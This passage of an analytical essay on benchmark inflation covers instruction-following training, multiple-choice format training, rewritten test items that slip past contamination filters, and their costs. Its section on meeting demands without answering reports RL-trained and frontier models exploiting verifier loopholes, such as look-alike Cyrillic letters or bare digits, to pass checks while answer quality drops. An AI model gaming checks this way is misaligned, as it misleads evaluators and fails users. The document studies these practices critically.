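Pyatkin and colleagues' recipe kept IFBench's types out of the training data, so its effect on IFBench is a test of transfer. These are their results for three models that had already had post-training:

| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
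|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its RL stage | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

All three models improved at least as much on IFBench as on IFEval. With IFBench as the held-out set, Tülu's Inflation Score is 11.1 − 19.1 = −8, so by this measure the IFEval gain isn't inflated. However, the models had much more room to improve on IFBench, and some of its instruction types closely resemble the training types. Both lists include placing a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. The training list also includes writing a palindrome, where IFBench requires ten, and copying a span counted in characters, where IFBench uses words. Some of the IFBench gain may therefore come from practice on near-copies of its instructions.

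It is less clear how much variety the transfer required. In one set of runs, the researchers always trained on the 29 new types and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but the number made less difference to IFBench scores. Increasing the total from 34 types to 54 therefore added little transfer when the extra types came from IFEval. The researchers don't report a run on IFEval's 25 types alone, which would show what the 29 new ones contributed. The closest comparison is Tülu 3's RL stage, which used only IFEval's types alongside maths and raised the IFBench score by 3.4 points, compared with 19.1 for the broader recipe. The two also differed in their prompts and training, so variety can't explain the whole gap.

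Even if the 29 types accounted for most of the difference, transfer was still cheap. They would cost $2,900, assuming each type takes an hour of engineering at $100 an hour. That is several times the price of the training run, but the developer pays it only once.

Other kinds of variety add almost nothing to the cost. Training with up to five or six demands per prompt worked better than stopping at three, even though neither test uses more than three. Models also seem to learn some types of demand from training on others. When the researchers left out all demands about letter case, or all those about detectable formats such as titles and bullet points, IFEval scores hardly changed. Leaving out length or keyword demands lowered scores more.

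The way a model answers also affects transfer. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to reason before answering. It reached 53.7% on IFBench, about eight points more than the Instruct version in the table, but scored slightly lower on IFEval. Reasoning requires more computation, and they allowed up to 10,240 tokens per answer instead of 2,048.

### Meeting the demand without answering the request

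The Python function above would accept 38 random words followed by "returns returns". IFEval's real verifiers have similar loopholes. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, describes a prompt that asks for a story and restricts the letter "i". The program never checks that the answer is a story, and a model can get around the restriction by using the identical-looking Cyrillic character. Heiner works for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data and so has an interest in criticising cheap tests, but anyone can verify the example.

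Models trained with RL tend to learn such loopholes. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained five model set-ups on the 95,373 prompts released with IFBench. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 10, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol without regard to the added demands. They found the same pattern in the public Olmo 3 models, which met more of the demands after RL but gave worse answers. Frontier models sometimes exploit these loopholes too. When asked to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned little more than the digits 0 to 4 and passed the check.

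Measured transfer therefore differs on tests that also grade the content of an answer. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on IFTrain, the training set that accompanies IFBench, and on LIFT-Train, their own alternative. LIFT-Train asks for whole documents and rewards the required content as well as the form. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are outside tests with criteria for content. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

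| Benchmark | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

During training on IFTrain, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5. The 16-point gain carried over to new types of demand but not to following instructions more broadly. LIFT-Train avoided the damage, but it raised scores by less than one point on each outside test, compared with 40 points on the benchmark made by the same process.

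Yoon and colleagues' results are similar on average but vary between models. Across three tests with written marking criteria, the trained models scored higher than their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Six of those 14 came from Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on, which improved on most measures, so the training isn't always harmful.

Protecting answer quality makes each IFBench point more expensive. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward from a model that rates the general quality of answers. Tülu then kept most of its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat quality, but reached only 30% on IFBench instead of 44.6%. That run took 1,100 steps, or about $210 of processor time at the same rate. This works out to $47 per IFBench point, compared with $20 for the original recipe. Yoon and colleagues developed a cheaper safeguard, which gives a bonus to answers that would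 also be plausible replies to the request alone. It kept quality at its starting level and beat the starting models in 40 of the 45 comparisons, but the average IFBench gain fell from 18 points to 7.7.

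## Multiple-choice exam questions

A program that marks a multiple-choice test only has to compare one letter with an answer key. MMLU, a widely used benchmark of this type, consists of exam-style questions on dozens of subjects, with four options each. An invented question in this format could be:

> Why do most coasts have two high tides a day?
>
> A. The Earth turns twice during each orbit of the Moon.
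>
> B. The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side.
>
> C. The Sun raises one tide and the Moon raises the other.
>
> D. Sea winds change direction at dawn and at dusk.

A model that can explain why there are two tides can still get a multiple-choice question about them wrong, because it also has to match each letter to its option, reject three plausible statements, and answer "B" instead of writing a sentence. A cloze test removes most of these extra demands. The evaluator shows the model only the question, calculates how likely the model is to continue with the text of each option, and counts the most likely option as its answer.

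The lettered version is much harder for small models. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, cites SmolLM2 as an example. SmolLM2 only began to beat random guessing on lettered MMLU questions after 6 trillion tokens of training, while its cloze score levelled off much earlier. The Gamayun team concluded that small models struggle mainly with the format, not the knowledge. They also found that models trained on more than 10 trillion tokens gained little or nothing on lettered questions from later instruction training. Format practice is therefore much less useful for a large current model.

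### Turning a passage into a question

A developer can make the tide question from two sentences in a textbook:

The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. This stretches the ocean into two bulges, and most coasts pass through both in a day.

The steps are:

1. Pick one fact, here the cause of the two tides.
2. Write a question about it that makes sense without the passage.
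3. Use the fact as the correct option.
4. Write three wrong options, called distractors, that might tempt someone who half knows the subject.
5. Shuffle the options and record the correct letter.

A teacher model can do all of this in one request. The prompt in *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), which presents an open collection of synthetic science texts, asks for four questions per passage, with the correct answers spread evenly over A to D so that a student can't gain by favouring one letter. It also tells the teacher to use the passage only as inspiration for topics. This makes the questions more varied, but the passage no longer guarantees that the answers are correct.

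*Programming with Data* (2026) stays closer to its source. Its prompt turns the subject of a factual statement into the question and what the statement claims about it into the correct option. The wrong options can come from unrelated statements. In its example, the question is what the diaphragm mainly does, and the wrong options are that it lowers blood pressure, filters air or stores oxygen. Such options cost almost nothing to produce, but anyone with a rough idea of the subject can reject them, so they give the student little practice.

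Machine-written questions also have typical faults. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025), a study of data science courses, lists questions with no correct option, duplicated options, or more than one defensible answer. In some, every wrong option contained a negation and the correct one didn't. A student model trained on many questions like these could learn to avoid options containing "not" instead of learning the subject. A program can catch duplicates and suspicious wording, but it can't verify the answer key.

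The main difference from arithmetic is that a program cannot check the answer key by calculation. It can recompute the 45 books in the library problem, but no formula gives the cause of the tides. If the teacher model wrongly attributes one of the tides to the Sun and marks C as correct, a developer can catch the error only by comparing the key with a reliable text or with another model's answer. Agreement from a second model is also weaker evidence than it is in arithmetic, because a model that guesses will match a wrong key one time in four, while two wrong calculations seldom give the same number.

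For *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia had the model DeepSeek-R1 answer each question several times. Where a question had no known answer, the majority answer became the key. If each of five attempts were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But voting removes slips much better than misconceptions, because a model with a misconception, such as the one about the solar tide, will probably repeat it in all five attempts.

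### Gains in the format and gains in knowledge

In 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested the effect of multiple-choice training data on its model DeepSeek LLM. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model gained over 10 points on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Its score didn't change on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions without answer options. With TriviaQA as the held-out set, the Inflation Score defined earlier equals the whole gain. TriviaQA isn't an ideal held-out set for MMLU, because the model could have learned some exam material that TriviaQA doesn't cover. Still, a broad improvement in knowledge should have raised both scores.

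If some developers use such data and others don't, comparisons between their models become unreliable. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports had started to mention practices such as adding instruction data to a model's first stage of training. The researchers fitted this equation to the scores:

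A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is the model's accuracy, C is the computation used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones at equal computation. That lead was over 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

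The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same data before testing them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. After three passes over this data, the newer models' lead was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a lot, often from the level of random guessing, while the newer ones had gained comparatively little. Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that most of the training questions test reading comprehension. These questions are unlikely to have taught the older models much law or medicine.

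To check whether the extra training had simply masked a real difference, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create the same lead among the older models. They trained copies of these models on the multiple-choice questions for one pass and left the originals unchanged. The copies outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and further training of both groups removed the difference.

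The researchers also changed the format while keeping the questions. ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use cloze scoring, and newer models had no significant lead on either. When the researchers rewrote both with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU. When MMLU was scored as a cloze test, that lead disappeared. This is the best evidence that the newer models were better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable. Memorisation can't easily explain the result, because a model that had memorised the test items should have done better in both formats.

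The adjustment moved models an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and moved one model 16 places. Generating the 100,000 questions, about 30 million tokens, would cost $60 at $2 per million tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on them for one pass takes a little under an hour on one modern processor, or about $2 at the rate assumed earlier. The total is about $62 for a gain of 7 points, or about $9 per point. A developer who uses the existing public questions pays only the $2 for training.

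Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't treat this kind of training as misconduct. Answering lettered questions is a real but narrow skill, and a developer only has to teach it once. The same MMLU-style training also removed the newer models' lead on the lettered versions of ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, so one dataset can be used for several benchmarks.

### Later tests of equal training

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 trained models. They compared the benchmarks' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.52 without the training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks agreed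 on which of two models was better 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

This is a broader test of the idea but not an independent replication, since two of its three authors also worked on the first paper. They left out six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as training that failed to improve more than 20% of the models, so the method may work less well on an arbitrary benchmark. MMLU wasn't among the 24 benchmarks.

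Wang and Heckel, from a different group, objected that the method's result depends on the training data. When they trained one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of several public datasets, its accuracy on the maths test MATH500 varied by more than 16%. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and needs only one question with a known answer. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts.

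In the published maths results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other researchers had trained further led the original by 27 points on average. After the original and these versions all received the alignment training, the lead almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, however, stayed ahead, which suggests that training on a strong teacher model's solutions had taught it more than the format.

These maths tests don't have lettered options, so the result supports the general point about familiarity more than the specific one about multiple choice. The method also trains on test questions, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* would count as leakage if a developer did it before reporting a score. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

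The Gamayun team similarly suspects that Qwen3's training data leans towards MMLU-like tasks. Qwen3-1.7B beats their model by 13.8 points on MMLU, but Gamayun is ahead by an average of 1.5 points on the other seven English tests in their comparison. However, Qwen3 was trained on about 14 times as many tokens, so its MMLU lead may simply come from broader knowledge.

### What a point costs on ARC-Challenge

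Chan and colleagues compared augmented answers, rephrased questions and new questions on ARC-Challenge as well as GSM8K. One seed question asks how many times the Earth rotates in a day, and a new question based on it asks how many times the Moon rotates while orbiting the Earth twice (the answer is two). The student started at 47.6%, and the teacher scored 93.9%. Since the teacher gets about 6% of such questions wrong, some of the training answers were probably wrong too.

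At $2 per million output tokens, a query that produces 500 tokens costs $0.001. An augmented answer takes one query, so it would cost $0.001, and a rephrased or new question takes two, so it would cost $0.002. The table shows the student's percentage score when the same amount is spent on each method.

| Spending | Seed questions | Augmented answers | Rephrased questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
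| $5 | 100 | 66.0 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| $100 | 100 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| $5 | 3,000 | 70.1 | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| $100 | 3,000 | 76.1 | 77.0 | 75.9 |

With 3,000 seeds and $5, augmented answers are clearly the best choice, since the developer gets twice as many examples and uses each question fewer than two times on average. With 100 seeds and $100, new questions led to a score almost 8 points higher. With 3,000 seeds and $100, the methods were effectively tied, because each score has a sampling error of about 1.4 points on a test of about 1,000 questions. Doubling the spending on new questions to $200 raised the score to 78.3%, the highest in the experiment.

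Chan and colleagues also estimated when to switch from generating new answers to generating rephrased or new questions. With 100 seeds, the switch came at 27 to 51 queries per seed. With their largest seed sets, it averaged about 16 queries per seed across three tasks. If that average holds for ARC-Challenge, a developer with 3,000 seeds should switch after about 49,000 queries, which would cost about $49.

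Each augmented answer costs the same, but the cost of raising the score by one point rises steeply as more answers are added. With 3,000 seeds, the first 1,000 answers cost $1 and added 16.3 points, or about $0.06 per point. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 answers cost another $90 and added 4.2 points, or about $22 per point. With 100 seeds, going from 5,000 to 100,000 answers cost $95 and lowered the score by 5 points.

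The first dollar or two of spending raised scores by a similar amount in every case. With 1,000 examples, all nine combinations of method and seed set scored between 61.3% and 65.9%. This large, uniform gain could come mostly from the student model learning the multiple-choice format. Cloze scores from before and after training would help show whether it did.

### Costs at a larger scale

A developer who generates questions from passages doesn't have to reuse a small set of seeds, because each document supplies different facts. The Gamayun team had Gemma 3 12B write four questions for each of about 95,000 web documents, or roughly 380,000 in total. They varied the labels between letters and numbers, upper and lower case, and different punctuation. New facts at this stage can make a model more likely to invent things, so the team used only documents already in their model's training data,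 which means the questions were meant to teach the format rather than the subjects.

Writing the questions would cost $76 at $2 per million output tokens, assuming 100 output tokens per question. Reading 1,000 tokens of each document would add about $24 at gpt-5-mini's input price. The total would be $100, or $0.26 per thousand questions. Running an open model like Gemma on rented processors could be cheaper.

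Questions with explanations cost more. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia started from the training questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used. One model wrote similar questions with the same format and difficulty, and another solved each several times, explaining the knowledge or reasoning behind each answer. This produced about 3.5 million MMLU-style examples totaling 1.6 billion tokens. Ai2 also used exam-style data for Olmo 3.

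At $2 per million tokens, the text of Nvidia's examples would cost $3,200, or $0.91 per thousand examples. At GPT-6 Luna's price, it would cost $800, or $0.23 per thousand. If Nvidia used the whole collection of seeds, it made about 35 examples from each seed. Chan and colleagues estimate that writing new questions becomes worth the extra query well before that number.

These figures leave out answers that a developer generates only to check the answer key. If the teacher solves each question five times, using 350 tokens each time, and the developer keeps one solution, the other four add $2.80 per thousand questions at the $2 price. The check then costs about three times as much as the example. Paying people to check the keys would cost $500 per thousand questions at the speed and wage assumed earlier, and few people at that wage could judge questions in both medicine and law.

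## Logic puzzles and short programs rewritten from test items

The sets of word problems and exam questions described above contain thousands or millions of examples. A developer can use far fewer if they closely resemble the test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) raised a model's score on a set of murder mysteries by about 20 points by training it on rewrites of only 125 test items.

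Those rewrites start from test items, so the result shows what training on data very close to the test can do, not what a developer can achieve by knowing only the format. Such data falls between benchmaxxing and test-set leakage, because the wording is new but the reasoning and the answer come from the test.

### Two ways to flatten a list

The rewrites are semantic duplicates, like the reworded library problem. One of the paper's examples comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with test cases that check each solution. The task is to flatten a nested list, for example to turn [7, [1, 4], [[9], 2]] into [7, 1, 4, 9, 2]. MBPP's own solution keeps a stack, a pile of things it still has to unpack. The researchers found another solution in the training data of Ai2's open model Olmo 3, in which the function calls itself on every inner list. In simplified form, the two approaches are:

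```python
def flatten_with_stack(items):
    stack, flat = [items], []
    while stack:
        x = stack.pop()
        if isinstance(x, list):
            stack.extend(reversed(x))
        else:
            flat.append(x)
    return flat

def flatten_by_recursion(items):
    flat = []
    for x in items:
        if isinstance(x, list):
            flat += flatten_by_recursion(x)
        else:
            flat.append(x)
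    return flat
```

Both functions return the same list, so a model that has learned one of them can solve the task. A search for long runs of shared words would probably not match the two functions.

### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the same experiment on three benchmarks: MBPP, the murder mysteries from a benchmark called MuSR, and ZebraLogic. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, in which the solver has to work out from a list of clues who lives in which house, what each person drinks and so on. The steps were:

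1. Split the test items into two halves.
2. Rewrite the items in one half.
3. Have a teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, write out a worked answer to each rewrite.
4. Train Olmo 3 7B Instruct on the rewrites and answers.
5. Test it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

For comparison, the researchers also trained copies of the student on the original items instead of rewrites. If a student improves only on the half of the benchmark used for training, it has mostly memorised those items. If it also improves on the other half, it has learned something that applies to the whole benchmark, and a gain on the related benchmark would suggest a broader ability. The researchers call a gain that stays within the benchmark "shallow generalization".

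For the MBPP benchmark, Claude reworded each question five times and wrote five new solutions, which had to pass the test cases. For ZebraLogic, a program shuffled the clues, and language models reworded the puzzle or swapped its categories, such as colours for shapes.

Sprague, Ye and colleagues (2023) built *MuSR* in a way that allowed deeper changes. Each mystery has two suspects. A program gives the murderer a means, a motive and an opportunity, and gives the innocent suspect only two of these plus a suspicious fact that proves nothing. GPT-4 then expands each fact into a tree of smaller clues. For instance, a suspect had the opportunity because they could get into the victim's study, and they could get in because they had a key. Finally, GPT-4 turns the clues into a story of about 1,000 words, with a chapter for each suspect.

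Sprague and colleagues published the trees along with the stories, so Spiesberger and colleagues could have GPT-4 write a new story around an existing tree, either unchanged or with some of the clues about the innocent suspect replaced. The murderer stayed the same in every version. Thankaraj and colleagues had also kept the solution structure when they made Factory-GSM, but they used their rewrites for testing.

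### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives accuracy in percent. The MuSR figures are for the rewrites that replaced all the clues about the innocent suspect, and the ZebraLogic figures are for those that only reworded the puzzle.

| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test items in the trained half | 125 | 500 | 210 |
| Before training | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies: trained half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
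| Exact copies: other half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Rewrites: trained half | 87.5 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| Rewrites: other half | 87.9 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Related benchmark, before | 28.3 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
| Related benchmark, after rewrites | 29.8 | 49.3 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on the rewrites raised scores as much as training on exact copies, and the untrained half gained as much as the trained half. The score on TrueDetective, a related benchmark of mysteries written by people, barely changed. With TrueDetective as the held-out set, the Inflation Score for the untrained half is 21.9 − 1.5 = 20.4.

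So few items were probably enough because the murderer in every mystery is the suspect with a means, a motive and an opportunity. A model that learns this rule can apply it to any of the 250 stories, including ones it has never seen. Mysteries written by people needn't follow it. The student also started above chance, scoring 66% where guessing would give 50%.

The 125 are test items, not training examples. The researchers made two rewrites per item at each level of change and sampled eight worked answers at a time from the teacher, so the student may have trained on up to 250 stories and 2,000 answers. That is still much less data than most of the sets above, and it is the same order of magnitude as the 1,000 augmented answers that added 16 points on ARC-Challenge in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

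A cheaper teacher gave most of the benefit. Students trained on rewrites with worked answers from GPT-4.1 mini scored 81% to 82%, compared with about 86% for students trained with answers from Opus 4.5 under the same settings. GPT-4.1 mini scored 84.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 91.6%, so both sets of students came within about six points of their teacher.

ZebraLogic gave nearly the opposite result. Exact copies helped both halves, but reworded puzzles had almost no effect, and combining all three kinds of rewriting lowered accuracy to about 28%. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and worked answers too different from the test. The gains were probably also small because logic grids have no simple rule like the one in MuSR, since each puzzle requires its own search through the possibilities.

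The researchers found exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic benchmark in the data for Olmo 3's RL stage, so the model had already trained on many puzzles that were supposed to be unseen. They think this probably explains why its ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, although RL on other tasks could have contributed.

MBPP's results are the hardest to interpret. Training on exact copies of half the test items raised the score on that half by 16.6 points and on the untrained half by only 2.4, which looks like memorisation. Training on rewrites raised the two scores by 8.7 and 7.2 points. Each of these scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between the methods on the untrained half is far from certain. As with ZebraLogic, the model had already been trained on similar material, because Olmo 3's training data contained semantic duplicates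 of every MBPP test item.

The rewrites also raised the score on HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks, by 11.7 points. This is more than the gain on MBPP, so by the Inflation Score the MBPP gain isn't inflated. *soft contamination*, an earlier version of the paper on Gavin Leech's website, suggests that the rewritten solutions were varied enough to force the student model to generalise. Their style may also have helped, because the prompt required an explanatory comment above every line of code, so the student was also learning to explain each step.

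Spiesberger and colleagues call their related benchmarks imperfect and treat an unchanged score on one as only weak evidence against transfer. Olmo 3 scored near chance on TrueDetective, so a modest improvement in reading mysteries might not show up there. ZebraLogic's counterpart was ARC-Challenge, whose grade-school science questions have little to do with logic grids. The evidence for shallow generalization is therefore weaker than it looks in the table, even for MuSR.

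### Text that only looks similar

Some of the MuSR gain could have come from training on any text that resembles a mystery. To test this, the researchers searched Olmo 3's training data for the texts whose embeddings were closest to those of the test items, left out duplicates, and trained on those texts instead. The MuSR score rose from 66.0% to 68.6% with texts from the fine-tuning data and fell to 65.3% with texts from the RL data. MBPP rose by 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error, and ZebraLogic fell to 22.9%.

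Topical similarity alone therefore didn't produce the gains. For MuSR, though, even the closest texts had a similarity of only around 0.40, and the researchers found nothing like a MuSR problem when they read them. Newly written mysteries with two suspects and a hidden rule would have been a stronger comparison, because they would have matched the format without reusing any test item.

### Four duplicates in 10,000 examples

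Training data may contain semantic duplicates of benchmark items even if the developer didn't target the benchmark. To estimate how many, Spiesberger and colleagues took the 0.1% of training texts most similar to each MBPP item and had a language model judge a sample of them. About 40% were semantic duplicates, or about 4 in 10,000 training texts per item.

They then tested this rate on MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewrites, four for each of 125 mysteries. Rewrites of each test item therefore made up 4 in 10,000 examples, and all the rewrites together made up 5% of the data. The table shows accuracy after ten passes over the data, compared with models trained only on ordinary examples.

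| Base model | Other half, ordinary data | Other half, with rewrites | Gain on other half | Gain on trained half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 | 15.3 |

All three gains on the other half are statistically significant, but Olmo 3's is the least convincing. The rewrites had made no difference to it after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the comparison model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Qwen3.5-9B was already 12.6 points ahead after five passes. The earlier version of the paper reported gains of 13 to 19 points on unseen mysteries.

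After ten passes over exact copies of half the mysteries, the Qwen models got at least 99% of that half right, but only 66% and 75% of the other half. A gap that large would show that a developer had trained on copies. Training on rewrites left a gap of only 3 to 7 points, so holding back part of a benchmark is a poor way to detect it.

"Natural rate" is a generous description, because although programmers all over the web have solved elementary tasks like MBPP's, few people write mysteries about two suspects with a means, a motive and an opportunity. Even for MBPP, the estimate is uncertain. At 4 in 10,000, the roughly 350 million texts the researchers searched would contain 140,000 duplicates of each item, but the researchers describe finding between tens and a hundred. They judged only a limited sample of close matches, which limits how many duplicates they could count, but the true rate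 could be much lower than 4 in 10,000.

The effect may also be smaller in full-scale training. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that a model can forget even test items it has seen 144 times if it trains on more than five times the data usually considered efficient for its size. Many current models train on more than that. But the rewrites in the MuSR run came during fine-tuning, late in training, when a model has less time to forget them. A developer who adds rewrites deliberately would presumably also add them late.

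### Why the usual filters miss rewrites

Developers normally try to remove test items from their data before training on it. Spiesberger and colleagues checked what nine model releases, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, disclose about this filtering. Almost all the methods look for shared text, either whole items or runs of 10 to 20 words or tokens. Only Gemini 2.5's report mentions a filter based on meaning, and it gives no details.

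The researchers argue that such methods fail to detect semantic duplicates. When they compared their own rewrites with the original items, embeddings were in most cases better at picking out the duplicates than measures of shared words were. They also sorted 1,200 duplicates of MBPP items and 1,150 duplicates of problems from the competitive-programming site CodeForces, all found in Olmo 3's training data, by how each differed from the test item:

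| Kind of duplicate | MBPP | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 2.2% | 15.3% |
| Reworded in the same language | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 42.9% | 63.2% |
| More general problem that includes the test item | 22.6% | 8.0% |
| Other, such as a translation into another programming language | 13.0% | 3.5% |

Filters that compare wording are unlikely to catch a different problem that uses the same algorithm. Whether such a problem should count as contamination is debatable, since programmers routinely learn an algorithm from one problem and use it on another. The researchers count it because the training text contains the solution to the test item. A stricter definition of contamination would give fewer duplicates and make the filters look somewhat better.

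Better filters are possible. The researchers trained two open-weight models to recognise duplicates. On held-out pairs, the models found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces ones. Finding the pairs to check is the expensive part. According to the earlier version of the paper, computing the embeddings used to find them took about two days on eight processors, or about $770 at the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier. That covered Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only 1% of the data for its first stage of training. Covering all the first-stage data would cost roughly 100 times as much.

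### What 125 rewrites cost

Writing the duplicates is far cheaper than searching for them. If a MuSR rewrite takes 1,500 output tokens for the story, 1,000 for the replacement clues and 1,000 for the worked answer, the 125 rewrites take 437,500 tokens and cost $0.88 at $2 per million. If the teacher's prompt for each rewrite also contains 10,000 tokens of instructions, examples and clues, that adds $0.31 at gpt-5-mini's input price.

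A higher estimate includes two rewrites per item and eight worked answers per story. The table compares the output costs at $2 per million tokens and at $40 per million, the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

| | One rewrite per item, one answer each | Two rewrites per item, eight answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Stories and clues | 312,500 tokens | 625,000 tokens |
| Worked answers | 125,000 tokens | 2,000,000 tokens |
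| Cost at $2 per million | $0.88 | $5.25 |
| Cost at $40 per million | $17.50 | $105 |

These figures exclude the cost of failed attempts. MuSR's original procedure retries a clue up to three times if it fails an automatic check, for example because it gives away the motive by using the word "motive". If the stories and clues took three attempts on average, the cost would rise from $0.88 to about $2.10.

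Training costs more than generating the text unless the teacher model is expensive. Each split-half experiment took two to three hours on eight processors, which cost $32 to $48. With the cheap teacher, text and training together cost about $2 per point for a 20-point gain on MuSR. Similar spending on rewrites produced almost no gain on ZebraLogic.

Staff time would again be the largest item. In *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, a funding request for the project's early stage, Gavin Leech asked for $15,000 for computing and $32,000 to pay two full-time staff for two months. The request raised no money on the funding site. Its budget would have covered research into several questions, so a developer would need far less for 125 rewrites. But even one day of an engineer's time at $100 an hour costs $800.

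For MuSR, a developer could make training data without the test items at little extra cost. Sprague and colleagues released the scripts that generate the mysteries, though they warn that quality may drop with models other than GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues used the original code to make 250 new mysteries. Training on exact copies of half the mysteries raised the score on the other half by 21 points, so new mysteries from the same generator would probably also help a lot. By the same reasoning, new tasks would probably help much less on MBPP, where training on exact copies of 210 tasks raised the score on the remaining tasks by only 2.4 points.

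## Recorded web and computer-use sessions

A training example for a website task is a whole trajectory, a series of actions that each depend on how the page looks after the last one. In 2025 a typical trajectory cost tens of cents, compared with a fraction of a cent for a word problem or exam question, which needs only one answer.

Take an invented task on a library's website: "Reserve the newest book about beekeeping that is available at the Northside branch." A successful trajectory could be:

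| Step | What the agent reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The home page | Types "beekeeping" into the search box |
| 2 | 64 results, most relevant first | Sorts them by date |
| 3 | The same results, newest first | Ticks "Northside" and "available now" |
| 4 | Three results | Opens the first one |
| 5 | The book's page | Clicks "Reserve" |
| 6 | A confirmation | Reports that the book is reserved |

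WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a map, and imitations of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. OSWorld tests agents on desktop software, where the agent sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. WebArena's sites run on the evaluator's own machines, so a developer can have an agent practise on the same sites used in the test without seeing a test task or buying a commercial replica of a website.

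Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Go-Browse*, did this as follows:

1. An agent explores a page and lists other pages worth visiting.
2. Models propose tasks that a user might want to do there.
3. A strong agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempts each task up to three times. A judge, which is a verifier that is itself a model, reads the record and decides whether the agent succeeded. Tasks without a success are dropped.
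4. Two cheaper agents attempt the remaining tasks several more times, sometimes starting on the right page instead of the home page, which makes success more likely.
5. The student trains on the trajectories that the judge accepted.

*AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) took its tasks from how-to articles on the web and had an agent follow the instructions on real sites. *AutoSurfer* (2026) and *SynWeaver* (2026) explore each site more systematically and write the task and the trajectory together so that they match.

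### Steps, text and yield

The cost formula for word problems also applies here, but g, the cost of generating one candidate, is now the number of steps times the tokens per step times the price per token. In AgentTrek, an attempt took about 11 steps of 8,027 tokens each, or 86,114 tokens in total, about 170 times the length of the invented word problem. Most of those tokens are probably text that the agent reads, since it must reread the page before every action.

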